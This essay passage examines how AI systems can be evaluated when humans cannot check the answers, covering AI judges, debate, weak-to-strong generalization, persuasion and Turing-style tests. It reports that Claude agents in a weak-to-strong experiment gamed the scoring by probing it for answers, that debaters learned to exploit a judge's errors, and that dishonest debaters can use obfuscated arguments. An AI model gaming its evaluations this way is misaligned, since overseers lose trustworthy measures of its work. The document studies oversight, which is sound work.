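His argument against simpler supervisors also depends on an AI that behaves well on exactly the inputs the supervisor will inspect. Testers can make that harder by choosing inputs at random. If an AI misbehaves on 5% of inputs, 100 random tests have a 99.4% chance of catching it at least once. But if it misbehaves on one input in a million, the same tests will almost certainly miss it. An imperfect verifier can therefore still be useful, but a proof that no verifier is perfect should worry anyone who needs to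 rule out a rare disaster.

### When an AI marks the answers

Developers already use AI to judge AI on a large scale. A language model receives a question, another model's answer and marking instructions, and returns a verdict. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, select training data and reward models during training. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains that human marking was too slow and expensive for this work, while older automatic measures were poor at judging what an answer meant.

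These judges tend to prefer longer answers and their own answers, and the order of two answers can affect which one they choose. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most developers still treat the verdicts as the truth or make only rough corrections.

Sometimes the answer key comes from an AI too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested AI judges on 54 folders of code. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model adjusted to agree with those experts had scored the other 39. So on most of the test, a judge that agreed with the key was agreeing with another model. The paper describes this as a weakness.

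Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a similar problem with a measure of its own progress. In September 2026 it reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The company acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. A model that overrates work like its own would inflate the figure, though the rise may well be real. People could estimate the size of this error by carefully rating a random sample of the same work.

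Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied how much human work such a combination can save. Suppose an AI judge marks 10,000 answers and passes 80% of them. People carefully check another 100 answers and find 88 correct, but the AI passes 82 of the same 100. Its pass rate on the sample is 6 points too low, so we can correct the estimate for the 10,000 from 80% to 86%.

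This removes the judge's bias on average, but the correction is only as precise as the small sample allows. Dorner and colleagues prove that AI verdicts can reduce the number of human-checked answers needed for a given precision by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the correct ones. They also prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the answers of the model it is marking (and at least half the time). The factor is then at most 2. If testers would have needed 1,000 checked answers without the AI judge, they still need at least 500 with it, even if it marks millions of answers for free.

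An example shows why a fairly accurate judge helps so little. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and a judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time, independently of the model's mistakes. The judge catches 45 of the 50 wrong answers, but it also marks 95 correct answers wrong. Most of the answers it rejects are correct, and the judge reduces the human work by only about a quarter.

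A weaker judge can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and scores models by how often they agree with it. Model A gets those 80 and another 10 right, and model B gets those 80 and another 15 right. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, a model agrees with the judge only when it is also wrong. Model A therefore scores 90 and model B scores 85, although A answered 90 questions correctly and B answered 95.

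Dorner and colleagues tested their limit on two benchmarks. The possible saving stayed below a factor of 2 except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models they used are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of models. It also applies to human judges who are less accurate than the AI they mark.

The limit is less strict when judging is easier than answering, so a less capable AI can be very useful as a judge. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor rises from 2 to 20.

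This partly answers premise 5. People can measure the AI judge's errors on a random sample they have checked independently, so nobody has to certify that the judge is intelligent or even unbiased. But if the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, people still have to do at least half the checking they would have done without the judge.

Without a checked sample, they can sometimes still rank the models. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, show that a judge can rank models correctly from right-or-wrong marks if its pass rates for correct and wrong answers are the same for every model, and it passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. For example, if it passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a model's score is 30% plus 0.6 times its accuracy. The more accurate model therefore scores higher, even if nobody knows the two pass rates.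 The judge that ranked A above B did not meet the first condition, because it passed a smaller share of B's correct answers than of A's.

Marks with three or more levels are less informative. Suppose two models receive these marks:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Model D | 30% | 40% | 30% |

D is the better model on average if the judge is harsh and gives half of all good answers a middle mark, but C is better if the judge is lenient and gives half of all bad answers a middle mark. We couldn't tell which model is better from more marks of the same kind, although Vossler and colleagues note that we might be able to with prior knowledge about the judge.

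### How debate is meant to work

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a method called *debate*, in which AIs argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do.

1. Two equally capable AIs defend different answers to a question.
2. Each presents evidence and attacks the other's case, for a fixed number of rounds.
3. A person or a weaker AI reads the debate and chooses a winner.
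4. If developers use the debate for training, the winner receives the reward.

Suppose an AI claims that a company's 1,024 expenses add up to £3 million, and its opponent says the total is wrong. The judge has time to look at only one receipt. The first AI gives a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to £3 million. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and the opponent picks it. The first AI then divides that half in the same way. After ten rounds only one expense is left, and the judge compares it with the receipt. If the original total was right, an honest AI can give correct subtotals throughout, and the receipt will match.

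In this example, exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. The judge also doesn't have to trust either AI, because each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

Irving and colleagues related this to complexity theory. If one AI presents evidence to a judge who can work only for a limited time, the judge can settle problems in NP, such as whether some of a haulier's crates add up to exactly ten tonnes. With two AIs that argue perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

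The haulier had no quick way to check the answer that no selection of crates works. In a debate, the AI that disagrees can win by listing a selection that works. If that AI would find such a selection whenever one exists, its failure to list one is good evidence that none does. Debate can also settle whether White can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. One AI plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge checks who has won at the end.

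Real AIs don't argue perfectly, and doing so might take far too much computation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two later attempts to deal with this. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in which an honest AI can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more. In 2025 they addressed *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest AI divides a false claim into so many plausible steps that its opponent can't find the faulty one.

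The judge still has to get the last step right. If judges regularly misread a certain kind of receipt, a dishonest AI can steer the debate towards a receipt of that kind.

### What happened when researchers tried it

In the first debate experiments, in 2018, two debaters revealed information about a picture to a judge who could not see all of it, which helped the judge classify it. Researchers then tried questions about long texts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the mixed results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debates did help when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. But a 2024 study found that when the judge could see everything, debate was not reliably better than letting the judge answer alone.

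Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in the early experiments the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate may have looked good partly because this made consultancy a weak comparison. The debaters could also quote from the hidden passage, so some of the gain may have come from giving the judge evidence rather than from better judgement.

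Elasky and colleagues avoided both problems. In their experiments, one AI wrote a solution and defended it, a *critic* could agree or disagree, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem. In their version of consultancy, the AI defended its solution without a critic present. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, whose solutions a computer could check. The table shows how many percentage points debate added to the judges' scores on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

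| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two results are too small to distinguish from chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, the judges mainly became less likely to accept wrong solutions.

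Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two critic-judge pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to report the critic's objection without testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that one independent criticism gave the judge most of the benefit and that later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

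Carro and colleagues tested 507 human judges across five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as "mirror life", which would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of no more than 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

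Judges chose the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time after. Consultancy made no clear difference, with 51.3% before and 48.8% after. When judges voted in groups, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is only slightly better than chance. Based on the percentages, about 92 people seem to have judged these debates, and if that many people guessed, they would do at least this well about 9% of the time. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant in their own test.

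AI judges gave less consistent results. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In panels of similar judges, members of a correct minority gave up their answers more often than members of a mistaken minority corrected theirs. In more varied panels, the opposite happened.

Some researchers now use debate to train models as well as to judge their answers. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, models trained by debate were less likely than models trained on an AI's ratings to find ways of earning reward without doing the task properly.

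### Judges who can be persuaded

If an AI can persuade people of almost anything, a judge's change of mind is weak evidence that the new answer is right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament. AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

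As well as changing opinions, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

Being persuasive doesn't make an AI wrong, and a good teacher also changes people's minds. The problem is that the same skill may work for false answers. Suppose an AI can convince a judge of a true answer 90% of the time and of a false one 80% of the time. If she began with even odds and finds herself convinced, the probability that the answer is true is

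0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

She may feel certain, but she has learned very little. This can give her new false beliefs, whereas sycophancy leaves her with the beliefs she already had.

Debate between two AIs should be safer than advice from one, because both sides are equally skilled. But this only helps if true answers are easier to argue for than false ones. If false answers are easier to make convincing, debate could get worse as the debaters become more skilled.

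Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage came largely from giving people more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Judges could therefore protect themselves somewhat by limiting the length of arguments and taking time to check them. But a strict limit could keep out evidence that an honest AI needs, since some true claims take longer to explain than to deny.

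### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Another approach is to assume that the judge will make mistakes and try to train an AI that doesn't copy them. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to study this with existing models, using a small model in place of the human judge. They called the effect they were looking for *weak-to-strong generalization*.

1. Researchers train a small model, the teacher, on correct answers.
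2. The teacher answers new questions and makes some mistakes.
3. The researchers train a larger model, the student, on the teacher's answers.
4. They train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

They then calculate the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct answers − teacher's accuracy).

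If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it is as accurate as the copy trained on correct answers.

A student can surpass its teacher because it has already learned a lot from its earlier training. If the teacher's mistakes follow no clear pattern, learning the correct rule may be easier for the student than memorising the exceptions. If they do follow a pattern, the student may learn that pattern instead.

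Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. On a task that involved predicting which of two chatbot responses was preferred, two human researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a cost of about $18,000.

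The best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the improvement was half a percentage point, which could have been chance.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. An agent could work out the correct answer to a question by changing its prediction for that question and checking whether the score rose. On the programming task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, so they didn't need the teacher. The researchers removed some of these opportunities, but the agents found others. The agents had seen so many scores on the test questions that 0.97 may overstate how well their best method would do on new ones.

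### Where the answers are already known

Calculating a PGR requires correct answers, both to train the comparison model and to score the student. The debate experiments also needed correct answers to check whether the judges had improved. Researchers therefore use questions that they can answer reliably but the weak judge can't. We want to use these methods on questions that nobody can answer, and expecting them to work there is an extrapolation.

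The gap between judge and AI may be much larger there than in the experiments. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who measured oversight in four games, including debate. Oversight succeeded less often in all four games as the supervised system became stronger. A method that works when a good model judges a slightly better one could fail for people judging a far more capable AI.

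Human mistakes may also be easier for a large model to predict than a small model's, because the large model has read an enormous amount of human writing. It has less reason to have learned the errors of a particular model with half a billion parameters. A student might therefore ignore a small model's mistakes but copy human ones, and we could measure a high PGR in the laboratory without detecting this problem.

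The questions that are easiest to score may be unusual too. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and puzzles because a computer can check the solutions. A critic can point to an input on which a program fails, and the judge can test it. A critic of a plan to reduce poverty may not be able to demonstrate a flaw so briefly. Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that their results apply to such subjects. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that training feedback also becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

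Researchers could reduce the extrapolation by holding debates about questions that nobody can answer yet but that events will soon settle, such as whether a drug will succeed in an ongoing trial. They would record the judges' decisions before the result arrives. If debate still made judges more accurate, we would have better grounds for using it on questions that will take longer to settle.

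## Can intelligence be measured without human beliefs?

Answer keys, debates and peer prediction all score answers, so they rely on premise 1, that an AI's intelligence shows in how many questions it answers correctly. Some researchers have looked for a measure that doesn't require anyone to recognise an answer as correct. The Turing test, the most famous alternative to counting answers, depends on human beliefs even more than an answer key does.

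### The Turing test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine without knowing which is which. The machine tries to pass for the person, and the person tries to help the interrogator. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

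A machine can lose Turing's imitation game by answering correctly. If the interrogator asks for the product of two five-digit numbers, a quick, correct answer could reveal that it is a machine, so it should answer slowly and perhaps incorrectly.

One objection to the Turing test is that it recognises intelligence only in things that can talk to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* replies that Turing claimed only that passing is good evidence of intelligence, so an intelligent machine might still fail. For example, a machine that refused to lie would fail if asked whether it was a machine. Another objection is that people are too easy to fool.

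Recent results give some support to the second objection. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analysed 1,023 five-minute games. The table shows how often interrogators took the AI for the human.

| AI | Students | Paid online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa 3.1, playing a character | 45% | 65% |
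| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% |

GPT-4.5 won most of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang. The same model lost most of its games without those instructions. LLaMa's result also depended on the interrogators. It lost slightly more often than it won against students, but won about two thirds of its games against the online participants.

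Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was the witness's writing style. Some judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something an AI should know, so an AI that knows more than people has to hide that knowledge to pass as human.

GPT-4.5's average score of 73% also shows that interrogators noticed a difference between the AI and the human, since they would have chosen the AI about half the time if they had been guessing. They took that difference as a sign that the AI was the human.

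Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes a three-way disagreement. Some people think language models have passed the test and show signs of intelligence, some think they have passed without being intelligent, and some think they haven't passed.

### Taking people out of the test

Hernández-Orallo (2020) argues in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* that testers should stop using people either as judges or as the standard to match. He points out that a machine may fool a judge because the machine is good or because the judge is bad. A test of likeness to humans also has a ceiling, because nothing can be more humanlike than a human. He sees the same ceiling in image recognition when people supply the labels, because a machine can then beat the average person only where that person disagrees with the labelers.

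Some tests have no such ceiling, but their scores are hard to interpret. One program reached 999,990 points at the video game Pac-Man, almost four times the best human score he cites. This doesn't make the program four times as good as that player, because the game's designers could have awarded points differently.

He would have a machine choose each question based on the earlier answers. The tester learns most from a question that the AI has an even chance of getting right. The result then carries one bit of information, compared with about 0.08 bits if the AI has a 99% chance. He thinks the tester need not be more capable than the AI. A simple program could make up a rule at random, show the AI some examples, ask for the next one and check the answer against the rule. But he leaves open how much intelligence it takes to test intelligence in general.

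A *recursive Turing test* uses machines that did well at one level as opponents or judges at the next. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, describe a version with a game called matching pennies. Two programs show heads or tails at the same moment. The predictor wins if the coins match, and the evader wins if they differ. The procedure is roughly this:

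1. Start with a population of programs, giving short programs a higher probability than long ones.
2. Let each program in a sample play many others, and average its results.
3. Raise the probability of programs that scored well.
4. Repeat with the new probabilities.

A program's new probability is proportional to

*r* × (old probability) + (1 − *r*) × (average score),

where *r* is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly the population changes. Suppose there are only two programs, a short one with probability 80% and a longer one with probability 20%. The longer one wins 90% of its rounds against the short one, and each wins half its rounds against a copy of itself. The longer program then averages 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and the short one 0.42. If *r* is one half, the longer program's probability rises to about 46% after one round of the procedure and 58% after two.

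The first programs may be very stupid, but as with chess ratings, we don't need a judge to assess them, then another to assess that judge, and so on, because whether the coins match is a matter of fact.

But wins don't always produce a consistent ranking. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example with three simple programs in which the second beats the first, the first beats the third, and the third draws with the second. A program that plays by tossing a truly random coin wins about half its rounds against any opponent, so it looks as good as a brilliant program that wins equally often. Averaging results over many opponents gives every program a score, but that score depends on which opponents are common.

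In *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe a version of the Turing test in which programs imitate one another. They admit that no computer could carry out the full procedure, and that even reduced versions would take too long. They suggest ratings like those in chess instead. A high rating would mean that a program imitates lower-rated ones well, but a low-rated program might still imitate a high-rated one better than the high-rated one imitates it. Some unintelligent programs, such as one that recites a million arbitrary digits, are also harder to imitate than intelligent ones.

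### Ranking systems by who can imitate whom

Mitropolsky (2026) proposed a general definition of relative intelligence in *What is Intelligence?*, a post for Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT. System B talks to an unknown partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or system A pretending to be B. A ranks at least as high as B if

probability that B guesses correctly ≤ ½ + ε,

where ε is a small allowance. A ranks strictly above B if, in addition, B can't pass for A. This removes the ceiling of the original test, since an AI would rank above us if it could pass for a person and no person could pass for it.

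In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) tried this on nine language models in 2,160 games. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Fooled the judge | Was right as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | 38% | 51% |

The models' average scores rank them in roughly the same order as standard benchmarks and leaderboards do, which is some evidence that the game measures a real difference between the models. But many of those rankings depend on human answer keys or human preferences. If we trust the game because it agrees with those rankings, we have no reason yet to prefer it where they conflict.

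GPT-5.4's results show a weakness in the definition. The model recognised another copy of itself in only 7 of 39 games and nearly always answered "different". A judge that always answers "different" is right half the time, so by this definition every system, even one that can't hold a conversation, ranks at least as high as that judge.

Strong judges benefited from asking more questions. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Opus detected the imitation 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% after three or more. When Gemini imitated Ministral, a much smaller model, it fooled Ministral nearly every time, even with eight exchanges. A weak judge may not know what to ask, however many exchanges it gets.

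The judges also relied heavily on style and identity. They asked about these in 88.5% of the analysed conversations, and about science, logic, facts and the like in 62.6%. In another experiment, the researchers told the judges to ignore style and test ability. Opus's success at detecting Gemini then fell from 22 of 40 games to 1 of 25, and at detecting Qwen3 32B, a much weaker model, from 24 of 25 to 7 of 25. Opus had apparently been recognising style more than ability. Telling it to ask harder questions restored only part of the loss.

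A system can also fail for lack of information. If B asks for a password that only copies of B know, A will fail however capable it is. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore tested a variant in which A first questions a copy of B. This made Gemini's imitation of Opus almost undetectable, but it made some other imitations worse, apparently because the imitator exaggerated what it had learned.

The ranking isn't always consistent either. With no allowance for better-than-chance guessing, A ranked at least as high as C in just under 60% of the cases where A ranked at least as high as B and B at least as high as C. The researchers prove that the ranking is consistent under certain conditions, including that a judge sometimes starts its own imitation game during the conversation. They don't claim that current models meet these conditions or that the scores measure general intelligence.

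### The shortest explanation

Another approach is to define the correct answer mathematically. In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado devised the *C-test*, which asks for the next item in a series such as abbcccdddde. The answer is e, because the series has one a, two b's, three c's and four d's, so it should have five e's. People who write ordinary intelligence tests choose such answers by judgement, but in the C-test the correct continuation is the one that follows from the shortest explanation of the series.

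The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a series is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can print "ab" a million times, so that series has low complexity. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them. The C-test uses a variant of this idea to measure the difficulty of each question.

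If the shortest explanation counts as correct, the answer no longer depends on what the examiner believes comes next. But somebody has decided on that rule, and the shortest explanation can be false. Most people would continue 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32, since each number is double the last. The same five numbers are also the most regions you can make inside a circle by marking one to five points on it and joining every pair with a straight line, but six points give at most 31 regions, not 32.

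The C-test is an example of what Chisholm calls methodism, because it starts from a criterion. It also tests only one ability, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that fairly narrow programs can do well on human IQ tests.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a much broader measure. They define intelligence by how well a system, or *agent*, does across a wide range of *environments*. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze with a prize at the end or a game of chess. The agent's intelligence is

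Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Suppose there were only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and one with 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

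| | Reward in the 3-bit environment | Reward in the 5-bit environment | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.106 |

Agent A comes out ahead because it does better in the simpler environment, although B has the higher average reward.

No judge has to recognise a correct answer, and scores aren't capped at human level. However, nobody can calculate the measure, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find the shortest program for each. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also object that simple environments can get far too much of the weight. If all the environments with a complexity of *n* bits share a weight of 2^(−*n*), those below 8 bits have 1 − 2^(−7) of the total, or more than 99%. An agent could then get a nearly perfect score while failing at everything we would normally call difficult.

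The length of a program also depends on the computer or programming language that runs it, called the *reference machine*. A program that takes 3 bits on one machine may take 5 on another. If a second machine swaps the complexities of our two environments, agent A scores 0.053 and agent B scores 0.144, so B is now more intelligent.

Any two standard reference machines assign complexities that differ by at most a fixed number of bits. This is often good enough for theoretical work on complexity, but a difference of only 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed how badly the choice of machine can affect the measure, and concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. If we agreed to use a machine that seems natural to us, our ideas about which environments are simple would affect the score.

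Researchers also rely on human beliefs when they check whether a measure works. In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a practical test that avoids the infinite sums and adapts to the agent. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues report that early trials didn't clearly show the huge difference between people and the AI programs of the time. They suggested that the tests included no other agents, and that human intelligence had developed largely for dealing with others.

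They may well have been right. But they could tell that something was missing only because they already believed people were far more intelligent than those programs. Early users of thermometers similarly relied on their own sense of hot and cold.

### How much must an AI agree with us?

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a deeper reason to doubt that we can measure intelligence without human beliefs. In essays from the 1970s, he asked how we could understand somebody whose language we don't know. We can observe which sentences the speaker accepts and in what circumstances. But what she accepts depends both on what her words mean and on what she believes, and we know neither.

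Davidson's solution, the *principle of charity*, is to assume she is mostly right by our own standards. If she says a certain sentence whenever it rains, we should suppose it means something like "it's raining". We could instead suppose it means "it's sunny" and that she is always wrong, but if we allowed that much error, any sentence could mean anything.

The same reasoning applies to a machine. Suppose an AI that has never seen human language prints "ka" when we give it 2 + 2, 1 + 3 or 5 − 1, and "lo" when we give it 2 + 3 or 4 + 1. We translate "ka" as four and "lo" as five because this makes its answers correct. If it later prints "ka" for 3 + 2, we can call that a mistake. But if no translation makes most of its outputs correct, we have no reason to say it is bad at arithmetic, because it may not be doing arithmetic at all.

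So a system must agree with us about a great deal before we can treat its outputs as answers, right or wrong. Davidson gave no percentage, and beliefs are hard to count. Most of the required agreement is about ordinary matters, such as whether it is raining or whether four is more than three, but some must be about matters close to the one in dispute. The three students and the College Board could disagree about the number of revolutions because they agreed about what a circle is, what a radius is and what it means to roll.

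This leaves plenty of room for disagreement on hard questions. Suppose we listed a million claims that people have opinions about, most of them as obvious as "snow is cold", and included the official answers to all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. An AI could reject every one of those answers and still agree with us on 99.75% of the list. We would have no trouble understanding it, and it might be right each time. So a system must agree with us on easy questions to count as answering, but more agreement on hard questions doesn't necessarily mean more intelligence.

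Even this may require too much agreement. Another philosopher, Richard Grandy, suggested in 1973 that we should interpret people as having the beliefs we would have in their place, including understandable mistakes. If an AI names a prime minister who has since resigned, we can suppose that it learned from older text instead of reinterpreting its words to make the answer right.

Davidson went further and argued that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. Critics reply that two speakers could understand each other while sharing the same errors. But even if most of a judge's beliefs are true, the judge could still be wrong about any particular disputed answer.

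The argument also applies less to systems that act than to systems that make claims. We don't have to know what a chess program believes to see that it has won, because the rules fix what each move is. The same is true of an agent that collects rewards in one of Legg and Hutter's environments. But if we want an AI to tell us whether a drug is safe, we have to know what its answer means.

A judge can misuse charity to explain away a real disagreement. If she believes circle A turns three times and the AI says four, she might decide it means something else by "turn". She can check by asking the AI how many times A turns when it rolls along a straight line three times as long as its circumference. If the AI says three, it is probably using the word as she does, and one of them is wrong about the circles.

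## What about answers that no independent check can settle?

Suppose a hospital has one donated kidney and two patients who need it. One is 25 and would probably gain more years of life from it. The other is 60 and has waited four years longer. An AI recommends the older patient, and the doctors disagree. The doctors can later find out whether the kidney worked, but no test will show who should have received it.

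Facts can still settle part of the dispute. If the AI chose the older patient because it expected the younger one's body to reject the kidney, the doctors could check that. But they might agree on every medical fact and still disagree about how much time spent waiting should count.

Ethicists can't supply agreed answers either. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It needed one verdict per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it could predict what its trainer would say. Consulting more ethicists wouldn't solve the problem, because they also disagree about general principles and whole frameworks.

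Many philosophical questions have no test. One is whether a perfect copy of you would be you. The copy would remember your life and insist that it was you, whichever answer is right.

It may eventually become clear whether a research idea is good, but only if somebody tries it, and researchers mostly try ideas they already believe in. Until then, they rely on one another's opinions. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second review would have rejected about half the accepted papers. These figures are consistent if each committee accepts about 24 of every 100 papers and the other rejects 12 of those, which makes 24 disagreements. Committees that accepted the same number at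 random would disagree on about 36, so the reviewers did only a little better than chance.

When a country adopts a policy, there is a fact about what would have happened otherwise, but nobody can observe it. A government can test a cash payment by giving it to some villages and not others, but it can't have its country both join a currency union and stay out. Economists can compare the country with similar ones that stayed out, but they have to decide which countries are similar enough.

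### Can trust carry over from other fields?

If an AI has beaten experts on thousands of questions that people could check, it may seem reasonable to trust it on those they can't. We often trust one another in this way. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers have found the same pattern across many kinds of mental test. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, someone better than about 98% of people at one can expect to be better than about 84% at the other. Her skill at the first is a reason to listen to her on the second, but not to treat her as the best judge available.

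But this correlation describes how people differ from one another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, distinguish *familiar intelligence*, which resembles ours, from *strange intelligence*, which combines strengths and weaknesses in ways we wouldn't expect. They think AI will remain strange because its architecture, environment and goals are so unlike ours. So even if skill at IQ-test puzzles goes with other abilities in humans, it may not in AI.

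It isn't even clear how far the finding extends to other animals. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* cites one group of researchers who see evidence of general intelligence within and across species, and another who find the evidence in non-human animals weak. A test that works well on people can also be meaningless for something else. The paper points out that a dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, although dogs clearly have some intelligence.

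Changes to a photograph that are too slight for people to notice can make an image-recognition system label it as something completely different. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say such a mistake doesn't prove the system is unintelligent, any more than optical illusions prove that people are. They also say that excellent results on one type of task can't justify assumptions about other types.

That second claim seems too strong if we have measured how well an AI's skill in one area predicts its skill in others. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests training an AI on easy problems, testing whether its skill carries over to harder ones that people can still check, and using the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't. If skill at geometry, chemistry and forecasting all predicted skill at law, we would have some reason to expect those skills to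 also predict how well the AI does on problems people can't check.

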